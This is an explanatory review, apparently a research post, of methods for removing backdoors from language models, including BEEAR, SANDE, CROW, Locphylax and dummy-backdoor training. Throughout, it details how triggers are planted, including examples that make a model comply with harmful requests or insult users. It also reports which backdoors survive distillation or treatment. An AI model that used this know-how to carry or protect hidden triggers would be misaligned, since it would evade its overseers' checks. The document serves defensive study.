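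Whether the student inherits the backdoor seems to depend heavily on what it copies from the teacher. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) used 3,000 ordinary questions to distill Qwen and Gemma teachers that refused any request containing a trigger. Students trained on the teachers' written answers refused 1.3% of triggered requests on average, compared with 2.2% for models that had received no distillation. Students trained to match the teachers' probabilities on the same questions refused 31% on average and 85.5% in the worst case. The team updated all the students' weights, so the fragility that Nief and colleagues found with LoRA doesn't rule out this kind of transfer.

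Written text probably carries less of the backdoor because it records only the words the teacher chose, while the probabilities also show how likely it was to choose others. Written text should therefore be better for making a safe replacement, and probabilities for exposing a backdoor in the teacher. In Mansurov and colleagues' experiments, using written text didn't reduce the transfer of knowledge. Students' average score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 26% to 31% with either method. But the teachers, which had been trained on questions from the benchmark, scored 57% and 65%, so the students were far from full replacements.

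A full replacement would need much more data, which could change the result. Dubiński and colleagues also passed on the French backdoor through sampled numbers alone, using a different kind of teacher and 4.5 million sequences. Other researchers have shown that some planted behaviours survive distillation, including behaviours designed to survive it.

More reassuringly, Sumit and colleagues found that their students showed no specific response to "tq" when none of the distillation prompts contained it, even though the students were trained partly to match the teacher's probabilities. However, they counted only refusals that began with the exact planted wording, so they could have missed refusals phrased differently. By a similarly strict count, all of Mansurov and colleagues' students had an attack success rate of zero, including the one that refused 85.5% of triggered requests in its own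 words.

A backdoor that passes to the student might become less precise and so easier to find by accident. Sumit and colleagues tested this by adding two-letter strings other than the trigger to requests, using students whose distillation data included some triggered prompts. When the trigger had appeared at random positions, Gemma teachers refused 14% of requests with the wrong string and their students refused 26%. When the trigger had always come at the end, Llama teachers refused 71% and their students only 6%. The Llama students still refused nearly every request with the real trigger, so distillation had made their backdoor much harder to find.

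## Can the behaviour be removed by changing the model's internals without a trigger?

A defender can also keep the suspect model and change its activations or weights directly, as NEEDLE does when the trigger is known. Without the trigger, the defender can't see which activations or weights it affects. Some researchers instead simulate the trigger's effect inside the model and train against it. Others train the model so that small changes to its input don't grow from layer to layer, mix its weights with clean ones, or subtract a change that resembles known backdoors.

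### Simulating the trigger's effect

In the toy model of fine-tuning, the tendency to misbehave was s = a + vt, and clean prompts never changed v because t was always zero. A defender who can't write a prompt with t = 1 may still be able to set t to 1 by altering the model's activations. The slope of the loss with respect to v is then about 0.99 instead of zero, so training the model to behave well under the alteration reduces v.

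In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) looked for such an alteration after comparing the activations of several backdoored models with and without their triggers. The triggers differed in length and position, but each moved the activations in a fairly consistent direction. This suggested that adding one vector to the activations could reproduce the trigger's effect on every prompt.

BEEAR alternates between finding that vector, δ, and training against it. It adds δ to the activations of the last five tokens at the ninth of the model's 32 layers. Write F(x, δ) for the resulting output on a prompt x, and L for the usual loss on a given answer. The search chooses δ to minimise the average of

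L(F(x, δ), bad answer) − L(F(x, δ), good answer).

The defender then fixes δ and trains the weights to minimise

L(F(x, δ), good answer) + L(F(x′, 0), ordinary answer),

where x′ is an ordinary prompt. The second term preserves the model's usefulness.

In most of the tests, the prompts were harmful requests, the good answers were the suspect model's own refusals, and the bad answer was the word "Sure". The defender therefore doesn't need to know the attacker's exact response, but must correctly guess that the backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests. Zeng and his co-authors warn that BEEAR may do poorly if the guess is wrong, for example if the attacker wants the model to output a particular web address.

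In seven models with backdoors of this kind, the treatment reduced the attack success rate with the trigger present from between 76% and 95% to at most 7.5%, as judged by GPT-4. All seven models also improved on MT-Bench, in which a language model grades a chatbot's answers out of ten.

An eighth model had the insecure-code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. Its code was unsafe on 8 of 17 test tasks before treatment and on none afterwards. But the defender had much more help here, because the bad answers came from a held-out part of the dataset used to plant the backdoor, which a real defender wouldn't have.

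The team also tried searching for trigger words instead of a change in activations. When the search used the real trigger's length and position, the attack success rate on one model fell to 3.3%, slightly lower than with BEEAR, but the search took 22.7 hours, compared with 0.1 hours for BEEAR. On another model, the real trigger came before the request, but the search placed its words after the request. The attack still succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 7.5% after BEEAR.

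### A separate alteration for each prompt

Latent adversarial training also alters the activations, but searches for a new change for each prompt. In the version that Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, the changes apply at four layers spaced through the model. If f is the part of the model before an altered layer and g is the part after it, the search chooses δ to minimise

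L(g(f(x) + δ), bad answer), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

and training then changes the weights to minimise

L(g(f(x) + δ), good answer).

The limit ε matters because a large enough change could make almost any model produce almost any output.

The team combined this with DPO, using pairs of harmful and harmless answers. The harmful answers came from a separate dataset, not from the backdoored models, so the defender needed only a rough idea of the target behaviour. The team tested five models that other researchers had backdoored by tampering with the preference data for reinforcement learning. A separate reward model scored the models' answers, giving safer ones higher scores. The table shows three of the five models.

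| Trigger | With trigger, before treatment | With trigger, after DPO alone | With trigger, after both | Without trigger, after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

Adding latent adversarial training to DPO lowered the MMLU score by less than one percentage point. The treated models still gave less safe answers when the trigger was present, especially when it was "ILoveAppleJuice", so they don't meet Kim and colleagues' goal. BEEAR came closer on two backdoors planted in the same way. After treatment, one model scored 2.71 with the trigger and 2.79 without it, and the other scored 2.75 with the trigger and 2.78 without it.

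Sheshadri and his co-authors suggest that their method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. That is a large claim, because they tested it on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, none of which came from that experiment. They say more cautiously that the results support but don't confirm the idea that training removes the circuitry behind the behaviour. In a related test, they suppressed a model's dangerous knowledge and then trained it repeatedly on just two examples of that knowledge. The retraining recovered about 60% of the lost score when the suppression had included latent adversarial training, and about 75% when it hadn't.

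The search may also find a way to make the model misbehave that is unrelated to the trigger. In the toy model, suppose a second internal feature, u, also produces the bad behaviour, so s = a + vt + cu. If the search raises u and leaves t at zero, training reduces c and doesn't change v. Anthropic's adversarial prompts failed in a similar way, by eliciting the bad phrase without the real trigger. Repeating the search after each round of training makes it more likely that the search will eventually raise t, but doesn't guarantee it.

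*Lethe* found BEEAR much weaker in some of its own tests. The tests used text classifiers, in which the target behaviour was a wrong label. BEEAR left an attack success rate above 20% in 6 of 30 tests. The highest rate was 83%, on a Llama-2 model that sorted tweets by emotion and had a trigger made of several separate parts. But Zeng's team designed BEEAR for models that generate text, and *Lethe* lists it as a method for that purpose only.

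### Learning a stand-in prompt

SANDE simulates the trigger at the model's input. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, place several trainable vectors in front of the prompt, where the model would normally receive the vectors for its first words. These vectors, p, don't have to correspond to real words. If r is the attacker's response and y is a good answer to the prompt x, SANDE has two steps:

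1. Freeze the model and train p to minimise −log P(r | p, x).
2. Freeze p and train the model to minimise −log P(y | p, x).

The first step finds an input that makes the model give the attacker's response. The second, called overwrite fine-tuning, teaches the model to answer normally despite that input. A defender who knows the real trigger can skip the first step and use the trigger in the second.

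A simpler method would train the model to make the whole triggered response less likely. The team rejected this because a triggered response may consist of the attacker's text followed by a good answer, and the training would make the good answer less likely too. Overwriting avoids this by giving the model a replacement.

The main tests used Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-4B, each trained on two instruction datasets. The trigger "Current year 2023" made the models output "You are stupid" almost every time. After SANDE, the attack success rate was at most 0.34%, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 95% or more. MMLU scores fell by 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points, and scores on a harder set of science questions fell by up to 5.4 points.

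SANDE requires more exact knowledge of the target behaviour than BEEAR or latent adversarial training. The defender must know how the attacker's response begins, and the method assumes that the planted text comes at the start of the output. One version, SANDE-P, needs only part of the response. In the tests, the first token was enough to cut the attack success rate to 0.13% or less, although MMLU scores fell by up to 4.5 points.

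The team argues that a defender could notice a strange response in use and still be unable to identify its trigger. This is plausible if the trigger is well hidden. But if the defender had also saved the prompt, it would contain the trigger, and the defender could test the treated model on it.

The same tests give another poor result for Neural Attention Distillation, which left attack success rates between 83% and 94% on these models.

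### Smoothing the changes between layers

Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) noticed that each layer of a clean model changes the internal representation only slightly, whereas in a backdoored model the trigger causes abrupt changes, mostly in the early and middle layers. They suspect this happens because the model overfits to its few poisoned examples. Their method, *CROW*, uses this difference instead of looking for a bad response.

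CROW measures these changes by the cosine of the angle between a token's representation before and after a layer. The cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction. With h(l, i) for the representation of token i after layer l, the consistency loss is

L_cons = average over layers and tokens of [1 − cos(h(l, i), h(l−1, i))].

For each clean training prompt, CROW first makes a small change to the input embeddings, the vectors that represent its words:

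h′(0) = h(0) + ε · sign(gradient of L_cons with respect to h(0)).

This pushes every number in the embeddings a distance ε in the direction that makes the layers less consistent, as a rough substitute for a trigger. CROW then trains the model on

L = L_answers + α · L_cons,

where L_answers is the usual loss on the unaltered prompt and the consistency loss comes from the altered one. The defender chooses α. A very large α would discourage the layers from changing anything, and the model would stop being useful.

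The intuition is that a small disturbance can grow as it passes through many layers. If each of 32 layers enlarged it by 10%, it would end up about 21 times as large, but at 1% per layer it would grow by only about 40%. Min and colleagues assume in their theoretical argument that a trigger is a small disturbance of this kind. A real trigger adds whole words to the prompt, so experiments are the main way to find out whether CROW stops it.

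Those experiments used 100 clean examples and took less than four minutes per model on a single GPU. The team planted five backdoors to cause negative or otherwise biased answers and five to cause refusals. The table gives the averages.

| Model and target behaviour | ASR untreated | ASR after plain fine-tuning | ASR after CROW | MT-Bench untreated | MT-Bench after plain fine-tuning | MT-Bench after CROW |
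|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, biased answers | 33.2% | 10.2% | 0.5% | 2.51 | 5.27 | 3.77 |
| Llama-2-13B, biased answers | 57.2% | 30.3% | 2.1% | 2.65 | 5.48 | 4.59 |
| Mistral-7B, biased answers | 53.3% | 42.5% | 1.8% | 3.41 | 5.30 | 3.93 |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 84.1% | 66.4% | 4.7% | 4.39 | 4.61 | 4.19 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 90.1% | 63.0% | 7.0% | 4.99 | 4.79 | 4.56 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | 85.3% | 78.4% | 1.7% | 5.18 | 5.11 | 4.54 |

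The figure for refusals in the untreated Llama-2-7B is the mean of the paper's five separate results, which differs from the paper's stated average of 92.1%.

The paper describes the attack success rate after CROW as consistently below 5%, but some results were higher. A backdoor made of several trigger words still worked 25% of the time on Llama-2-13B. A simpler one worked 19.6% of the time on Llama-2-7B until the team raised α by 1, which brought the rate below 3%. A defender without the trigger wouldn't have known that α was too low. Raising it as a precaution can hurt performance. On a code-writing model, increasing α from 5.5 to 11 reduced the MT-Bench score from 3.95 to 3.23. Refusal backdoors also generally needed a higher α, so the best setting depends on the target behaviour, which the defender is assumed not to know.

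CROW's effect on usefulness depends on the baseline. Models backdoored to give biased answers scored higher after CROW than before it, but planting the backdoor had badly damaged them, and plain fine-tuning on the same amount of clean data helped them much more. BEEAR's gains are also measured against damaged models. One rose from 3.62 to 4.23 on MT-Bench, but it had scored 6.37 before poisoning. *TARE* (2026), in its full title, recommends a better baseline, a "never-poisoned twin" of the model.

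Min's team didn't test CROW against an attacker who had trained the backdoor to avoid abrupt changes between layers. Researchers who later compared defences found that both CROW and BEEAR did poorly when the trigger was a style of writing.

### Diluting the backdoor with clean weights

*Lethe* merges the suspect model with a clean one, without searching for a disturbance. We can see why this might work by averaging the weights of the backdoored toy model (a = −5, v = 10) with those of a clean one (a = −5, v = 0), where m is the clean model's share of the average.

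| Share of the clean model, m | v after merging | Probability of misbehaving with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99.3% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 11.9% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.8% |

Both models respond the same way to prompts without the trigger, so merging them doesn't change those responses. However, merging would weaken any useful ability that only the suspect model had, just as it weakens the backdoor.

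*Lethe* uses a slightly different average, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights:

θ_merged = [sin((1 − m)φ) / sin φ] · θ_suspect + [sin(mφ) / sin φ] · θ_clean.

Here φ is the angle between the two sets of weights. When φ is small, this is almost the same as the ordinary average.

The method also picks out keywords in each prompt and appends their dictionary definitions, which are meant to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. This step doesn't change the model, so the defender has to keep doing it for as long as the model is in use.

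*Lethe* tested five attacks on three models and two classification tasks. After treatment, no attack succeeded more than 6.6% of the time, and accuracy on clean text fell by at most 2.6 percentage points. On the tweet classifier where BEEAR had failed, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 3.1% and accuracy rose from 91.3% to 93.0%. Plain fine-tuning had no effect on that backdoor, but it reduced the attack success rate to below 9% for eight of the other nine Llama-2 backdoors, so *Lethe* had less of an advantage on those eight.

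The defender needs a trusted base model as well as clean data. In the situation the researchers describe, a customer gives a pretrained model to an outside company for fine-tuning and gets a backdoored model back. The customer still has the original and trains the clean model from it. Someone who downloads a suspect model and doesn't trust its base model can't do this. And as with W2SDefense, if the clean model already does the task well, the defender could use it instead of the backdoored one.

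*Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes almost the same method and appears to be an earlier version of *Lethe*. The main difference is that in *Neutralizing Backdoors*, another language model wrote the added text to contradict the backdoored model. All five of the paper's authors also worked on *Lethe*, whose algorithms still have "Information Conflict" in their titles, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence.

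The SANDE experiments provide some independent support for dilution. Li and colleagues tested fine-mixing, an older method that mixes the suspect weights with those of a clean pretrained model and then fine-tunes the result. It cut the attack success rate to zero in all four main tests, while MMLU fell by 1.1 to 3.3 points. It too requires clean pretrained weights.

### Subtracting what backdoors have in common

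Merging weakens everything that differs between the two models. ProtoPurify, the method in *Plato's Form*, tries to weaken only the differences that look like a backdoor. The defender produces examples of such differences by simulating attacks on the base model. For each attack, they train one copy of the model on clean data and another on a poisoned version of the same data, then subtract the first copy's weights from the second's to get a "backdoor vector".

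The defender combines these vectors into several prototypes and picks the one that best matches the suspect model. They then identify the layers in which the backdoor seems strongest and weaken the parts of those layers' weights that align with the prototype. If Δ is the change from the base model's weights to the suspect model's, and b is the prototype scaled to length 1, a simplified version of the last step is

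Δ′ = Δ − λ(Δ · b)b,

where λ sets how much to remove.

This step resembles NEEDLE's edit, but b comes from other backdoors, so b may be slightly wrong. In the film-review classifier, the weights were w = 3 for the content of the review and v = 8 for the trigger. Suppose both weights were zero in the base model. When λ is 1, a perfect prototype, b = (0, 1), gives w = 3 and v = 0. A prototype about 16 degrees off, b = (0.28, 0.96), gives w ≈ 0.61 and v ≈ −0.18. The trigger no longer works, but the probability of correctly labelling a bad review falls from 95% to 65%. Restricting the edit to a few layers, as ProtoPurify does, should limit this kind of damage.

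The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the exact response, but the simulated attacks must resemble the real one closely enough to change the weights in a similar direction. An attacker could look for a backdoor that changes the weights differently. The defender also needs a base model they trust, because a backdoor already in it would be in both copies and so be missing from the difference between their weights.

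Jianwei Li and Jung-Eun Kim claim to avoid both kinds of requirement in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (ICLR 2026), which Kim and colleagues cite. The significance of such a claim depends on what counts as knowledge. For example, the SANDE paper describes SANDE-P as working "without any information", although the method received the first token of the attacker's response.

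## Can a backdoor planted by the defender neutralise an unknown one?

A defender can't write prompts that contain an unknown trigger, but they can plant a second backdoor whose trigger they know. ProtoPurify does this in separate copies of the base model, whereas other methods put the defensive backdoor in the same model as the attacker's. Some of these methods keep it there permanently, and the defender adds its trigger to every input, relying on the resulting safe response to override the attacker's. Others plant the defensive backdoor and then train it away, hoping the attacker's backdoor will disappear with it.

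### Adding the defender's trigger to every input

Wei, Zha and Wu (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor*, describe a method of the permanent kind for image classifiers, called PDB. The defender is about to train a classifier on images that may include poisoned ones. They also have a smaller set of clean images, but don't know the attacker's trigger or target label. PDB has three steps:

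1. Copy the clean images, add the defensive trigger to the copies, and change each label y to h(y) = (y + 1) mod K, where K is the number of classes.
2. Train the classifier on the whole suspect dataset together with the relabelled copies.
3. When the classifier is in use, add the defensive trigger to every image and reverse the change of label: h⁻¹(y) = (y − 1) mod K.

With classes numbered 0 to 9, the defender trains the classifier to label an image from class 3 as 4 when it contains the defender's trigger. In use, the classifier outputs 4 for such an image, and the defender subtracts 1 to recover the correct class. If the image also contains the attacker's trigger, which is meant to make the classifier output 0, the defence works if the classifier still outputs 4.

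The defender can gain an advantage in this competition because they control the training. In the experiments, the classifier was trained on each defensive example five times in every pass through the data, along with versions containing random noise. The defensive trigger was a patch with a pixel value of 2, whereas the pixels of an ordinary image lie between 0 and 1. An attacker who can submit only ordinary images therefore can't reproduce it.

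On CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training images poisoned, PDB cut the average attack success rate across seven attacks from 95.0% to 0.7%, while accuracy fell from 92.9% to 91.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the average attack success rate across six attacks fell from 99.6% to zero. Two of those attacks had badly damaged the classifier's accuracy, which PDB raised. Against the other four, PDB lowered accuracy by two to three percentage points. When Wei and colleagues varied the share of poisoned CIFAR-10 images from 1% to 40% for three of the attacks, the average attack success rate stayed below 1%.

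These attack success rates can miss some failures of the defence. If the attacker's backdoor overrides the defender's in the ten-class example, the classifier outputs 0 and the defender's subtraction turns this into 9. A success rate computed after the subtraction wouldn't count this wrong answer, because it isn't the attacker's label. Measurements inside the network give better evidence that the defensive backdoor overrides the attacker's. For one attack, the team compared activations on the same images with and without the attacker's trigger. The attacker's trigger changed the activations much less when the defensive trigger was also present.

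Adding 1 to a label makes no sense when the output is free text. *P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to language models. Its method, Poison-to-Poison, gives the defensive trigger new labels that the attacker's data never used. If a task has n labels, label i becomes i + n. In a film-review task, "negative" and "positive" can become "bad" and "good". For summaries and mathematics problems, the defender adds a fixed prefix to the unchanged answer.

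The defender alters 20–30% of the training examples in this way, using a short prompt as the trigger, and fine-tunes the model on the original and altered examples together. When using the model, they add the prompt to every input. For classification, they accept only the new labels and translate them back to the originals. The attacker trained the model to write "negative" when their trigger appears, but that answer is no longer accepted. The attack can still succeed if the trigger also makes the model more likely to choose the new label "bad".

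The team tested six attacks on film reviews with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The defence cut the attacks' success rates from at least 94% to between 0.3% and 13.8%, and accuracy on clean reviews rose slightly. It did less well on customer reviews, where one attack still succeeded 19.7% of the time. In the mathematics tests, where the attacker wanted the model to answer 0.1, the success rate fell from between 85% and 94% to below 1%, and accuracy changed by at most 3.5 percentage points in either direction. In a model that writes summaries, the backdoor's success rate fell from 95.6% to 0.2%.

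The examples that the defender alters should be clean. If some contain the attacker's trigger, the model trains on inputs with both triggers and may learn to output the new version of the attacker's label. Zhao and colleagues list such contaminated examples as a possible security risk.

PDB and Poison-to-Poison both work during training on possibly poisoned data, so neither repairs a finished model. They also leave the attacker's backdoor in the weights. Wei and colleagues say that an image with only the attacker's trigger still gets the attacker's label. A company that runs its own model can add the defensive trigger to every request, but if it publishes the weights, other people can run the model without that trigger.

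### Planting two backdoors in a finished model

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Locphylax, a defence for models that someone else has trained. The defender needs some clean examples of the model's task, but doesn't need to know the trigger, the target behaviour or how the attacker planted the backdoor.

The defender begins by planting two backdoors of their own. In the main example, the triggers are "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", and both make the model reply "What can I say". The defender trains the model to give this reply to triggered prompts and correct answers to clean ones. At the same time, a clustering loss pulls the model's internal responses to the two triggers together:

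L_cluster = sum over the two triggers k of the average of ( ‖hᵢ − μ_k‖² + ‖hᵢ − μ_other‖² ).

Here hᵢ is the final layer's hidden state for an example i that contains trigger k. The average hidden state for that trigger is μ_k, and μ_other is the average for the other planted trigger. The loss is small only if all the triggered examples end up close together. The full loss is

L = L_answers + α · L_cluster,

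where L_answers is the usual loss on the desired replies. The method sets α to the power of ten that gives both parts the same order of magnitude at the start. If they begin at 2 and 300, for example, α is 0.01.

None of this training includes the attacker's trigger, but the planted reply spreads to it anyway. One of the poisoned models put "Aha" before its answer whenever a film review contained "Current year 2024". After the defender planted the two new backdoors, the model answered the same review with "What can I say?" instead. Lin and colleagues call this overwriting and report that it happens to some extent without the clustering loss, which they added to make the overwriting more complete.

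In the last stage, recovery fine-tuning, the defender trains the model on clean prompts and on prompts with the planted triggers, this time pairing both with correct answers. Since the attacker's trigger now produces the planted reply, this training should correct the model's response to that trigger too. In the film-review example, the model went back to answering "Negative".

The main tests used film reviews and three kinds of trigger: the single word "cf", the phrase about the year, and several lines of Shakespeare. The table gives the average attack success rate.

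| Treatment | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 60.1% | 55.3% | 89.3% |
| PDB | 39.9% | 18.1% | 39.0% |
| Fine-mixing | 18.7% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Locphylax | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

With Locphylax, the attack success rate averages 4.41% across the three models, and accuracy on clean reviews rose slightly on all three. The results of the other treatments depended heavily on the trigger. On Mistral, distillation cut the success rate from 90% to 1% for the single-word trigger but left it at 93% for the phrase. PDB, which Wei's team designed for image classifiers, nearly removed the single-word backdoor but had no effect on the one triggered by lines of Shakespeare. Fine-mixing came closest to Locphylax, but it requires clean pretrained weights.

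The attacker's trigger in these tests only added "Aha" to an otherwise correct one-word answer, and recovery fine-tuning trains the model to give only the correct answer. The 4.41% rate is therefore weak evidence about backdoors that change which requests a model will carry out.

Lin's team also tested some more serious behaviours. Two of the models, which other researchers had poisoned through reinforcement learning, complied with harmful requests after a trigger. In others, an attacker had edited the weights to make the model misclassify news. The attack success rate after treatment was at most 8.25%. To check whether Locphylax works only on the first few words of a response, the team planted a backdoor that began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer. Locphylax cut its success rate to zero on both models tested, but the test had only 26 examples, and some other treatments also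 reached zero on one model. Locphylax did worst when the trigger was a sentence structure, which still worked 23% of the time.

### Do the backdoors really merge?

Lin and colleagues attribute their results to the old and new backdoors gathering in one region of the model's final layer. They show this with t-SNE, a technique that plots high-dimensional data in two dimensions. In the middle layers, prompts with different triggers are scattered in complicated patterns, but in the final layer they cluster together, away from the clean prompts.

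The maps are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than they appear. The final hidden state determines the next word, so two triggers that produce the same reply should have similar final states, even if the model computes that reply differently for each.

A second experiment tested which attention heads the triggers depended on. Attention heads move information between words in a language model. The team disabled one head at a time by making it spread its attention evenly, then measured how far the attack success rate dropped. In a poisoned Qwen model, the attacker's trigger depended most on layer 18 before the defender planted the new backdoors. Afterwards it depended most on layer 4, as the new triggers did. Disabling a single head in the layer that mattered most reduced the success of the attacker's trigger by 40% on average before planting and by 94% afterwards. A model poisoned through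 reinforcement learning showed a similar shift between layers. Planting therefore seems to have changed how the model processes the attacker's trigger, in a way that lets the later correction affect it.

*BackFlush* (2026) claims that adding auxiliary data to a compromised model and then making the model unlearn it also removes existing backdoors. It finds that a new backdoor is easier to plant in a model that already has one than in a clean model, and proposes using this difference to detect backdoored models. Bouger and colleagues found that training a model to ignore one trigger can suppress others, so they suggest planting controlled backdoors and then removing them.

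### When removing one backdoor would remove another

Suppose the attacker's trigger and the defender's trigger both act on the same internal switch, which then produces the bad behaviour. An extension of the toy model shows why this may or may not be enough:

s = a + g(vt + ud).

The score s and the attacker's trigger t have the same meanings as before, and d is 1 if the defender's trigger is present. The weights v and u set how strongly each trigger turns the switch on, and g sets how strongly the switch affects behaviour.

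The defender trains the model to behave well on prompts with their own trigger, so d is 1 and t is 0. This training can change a, g and u, but not v. Lowering g disconnects the switch and stops both backdoors. Lowering u only makes the model ignore the defender's trigger. The table shows the effect of gradient descent with very small steps on two models that start with a = −5.

| | Model A | Model B |
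|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | g = 1, v = u = 10 | g = 10, v = u = 1 |
| Misbehaviour with either trigger before training | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Weights after training | g ≈ 0.01, u ≈ 9.95 | g ≈ 9.95, u ≈ 0.01 |
| Misbehaviour with the defender's trigger afterwards | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Misbehaviour with the attacker's trigger afterwards | 0.7% | 99.2% |

The gradient of the loss with respect to g is proportional to u, and the gradient with respect to u is proportional to g, so training mostly changes whichever is smaller. The two models behave identically before treatment. Afterwards, they still behave identically on every prompt the defender can write, but the attacker's backdoor is almost untouched in Model B and gone from the other model. Anthropic's adversarial training may have failed in the same way as the treatment of Model B.

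### Comparing what two triggers do inside a model

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, by researchers at NTT and Tohoku University, looks for signs of a shared mechanism before trying to exploit it. For a trigger t, the trigger-activated change at layer l is

TAC_l(t) = average over prompts x of [h_l(x with t) − h_l(x)],

where h_l is the activation at the last token of the prompt. The subtraction cancels most of what depends on the prompt itself and leaves the direction in which the trigger pushes the model. The team averaged over 50 prompts and compared two triggers by the cosine of the angle between their changes, which is 1 when the directions are the same.

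The six triggers were two words or strings, two writing styles (the Bible and Shakespeare) and two sentence structures, and all of them made the model comply with harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, pairs of triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. Pairs of different types, such as a word and a style, still had a similarity of 0.6 to 0.8.

Both triggers lead to similar answers, which alone might make their activations similar. The team checked this in two ways. For four of 99 test prompts, the two triggers produced clearly different answers, such as a description from one and code from the other, but the activation changes remained similar. For another 16 prompts, the team found a suffix that got the model to comply without a backdoor, with answers that closely matched those from the triggers. The activation changes from the two triggers were still more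 similar to each other than to those from the suffix. The samples are small, and the team presents the first check as supporting evidence only.

A high cosine doesn't guarantee that removal will carry over. In the toy example, both triggers turn on the same switch in Model A and in Model B, so the cosine at the switch is 1 in both. Only training shows whether the model disconnects the switch or learns to ignore one trigger.

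### Planting and removing a dummy backdoor

The defender first plants the dummy backdoor by fine-tuning the suspect model on 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic", each paired with a harmful answer. This phase also includes 200 harmful requests without the word, paired with refusals, so that the model doesn't become less safe in general. The defender then removes the dummy backdoor by fine-tuning on 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", now paired with refusals. Both phases use LoRA and together take less than nine minutes on one GPU.

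The team planted three kinds of unknown backdoor in models from three families. The triggers were a long random string, Shakespearean style and a question-like sentence structure. Each cell in the middle columns gives the attack success rate before the dummy backdoor was planted, then the rate after it was removed.

| Model | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure | Average MT-Bench score |
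|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.84%, 1.01% | 92.93%, 7.07% | 77.78%, 2.02% | 5.18, 5.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.85%, 1.01% | 87.88%, 3.03% | 74.75%, 1.01% | 5.14, 5.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.78%, 0.00% | 86.87%, 1.01% | 54.55%, 0.00% | 4.60, 4.08 |

Planting the dummy backdoor rarely weakened the unknown one. On Llama, attack success rates were still 80% to 92% after planting, so the reduction came from the removal phase. In Locphylax, by contrast, planting is supposed to overwrite the attacker's response. The team reports no substantial loss of usefulness, but Mistral's score fell by about half a point out of ten.

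The method can also work during training. The defender mixes the dummy examples into fine-tuning data that may already be poisoned, then runs the removal phase. Most of the further tests used this version. It reduced the success rates of three unknown backdoors in the same model to 4% or less, and worked on Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. It also worked on a 1.5-billion-parameter model when the team updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, leaving success rates between 2% and 6%.

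Dummy backdoors worked for behaviours other than compliance with harmful requests, provided that the dummy matched the attacker's. In Mistral, the success rate of a backdoor that put "You are stupid" before each answer fell from 100% to 1.5%. In a mathematics test, a trigger had reduced Llama's accuracy to 2%. After removal, accuracy with the trigger rose to 70.5%, close to the 72% without the trigger.

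### What the dummy adds to ordinary safety training

On Llama-3.1-8B, the team compared the dummy method with CROW, BEEAR and plain safety fine-tuning, which uses harmful requests without a trigger, paired with refusals.

| Treatment | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure | Lowest MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain safety fine-tuning | 57.58% | 87.88% | 24.24% | 5.32 |
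| CROW | 75.76% | 90.91% | 76.77% | 4.89 |
| BEEAR | 8.08% | 58.59% | 16.16% | 1.59 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.01% | 7.07% | 2.02% | 5.19 |

BEEAR did well against the random string but ruined the model. CROW barely helped. The team tried only one value of CROW's main parameter, α = 10, and mostly kept default settings, so both methods might do better with more tuning.

The most important comparison is with plain safety fine-tuning, because the removal phase teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, and that alone might weaken a backdoor designed to stop refusals. For the sentence-structure trigger, plain fine-tuning cut the attack success rate from 78% to 24%, so most of the reduction didn't require a dummy backdoor. The dummy method lowered the rate by 57 percentage points more than plain fine-tuning did for the random string, 81 more for Shakespearean style and 22 more for the sentence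 structure.

Those extra reductions may not all come from a shared mechanism. The suspect model refuses nearly all harmful requests that lack a trigger, so plain fine-tuning gives it little to learn. After the planting phase, it complies with most requests that contain "BadMagic", so the same refusals produce a large loss and much larger changes to the weights. Some of these changes may simply make the model more likely to refuse. A better control would train the model to refuse harmful requests that it still answers for some other reason, such as an added suffix from the activation experiment.

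The measurements are also biased towards the defence. The team counted an attack as successful if the response contained none of a list of refusal phrases, and every test prompt was a harmful request, so a model that had learned to refuse anything written in Shakespearean style would get a perfect score. MT-Bench wouldn't reveal this, because its questions aren't in that style. Each result comes from a single run with 99 prompts, so a difference of one or two percentage points is only one or two answers.

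### The dummy trigger worked before anyone had planted it

When the unknown trigger was the random string, adding "BadMagic" to harmful requests made the suspect models comply more often even before the planting phase, when it should have had no effect. Compliance rose from 5% to 33% on Llama, from 14% to 34% on Qwen, and from 4% to 12% on Mistral.

The attacker's backdoor therefore responded partly to any unfamiliar word in the prompt. This makes the result for the random string weaker evidence of generalisation, because some of the defender's training prompts with "BadMagic" already activate the unknown backdoor, and training can act on it directly. In the toy model, t would be between 0 and 1 on these prompts instead of zero, and v would change too.

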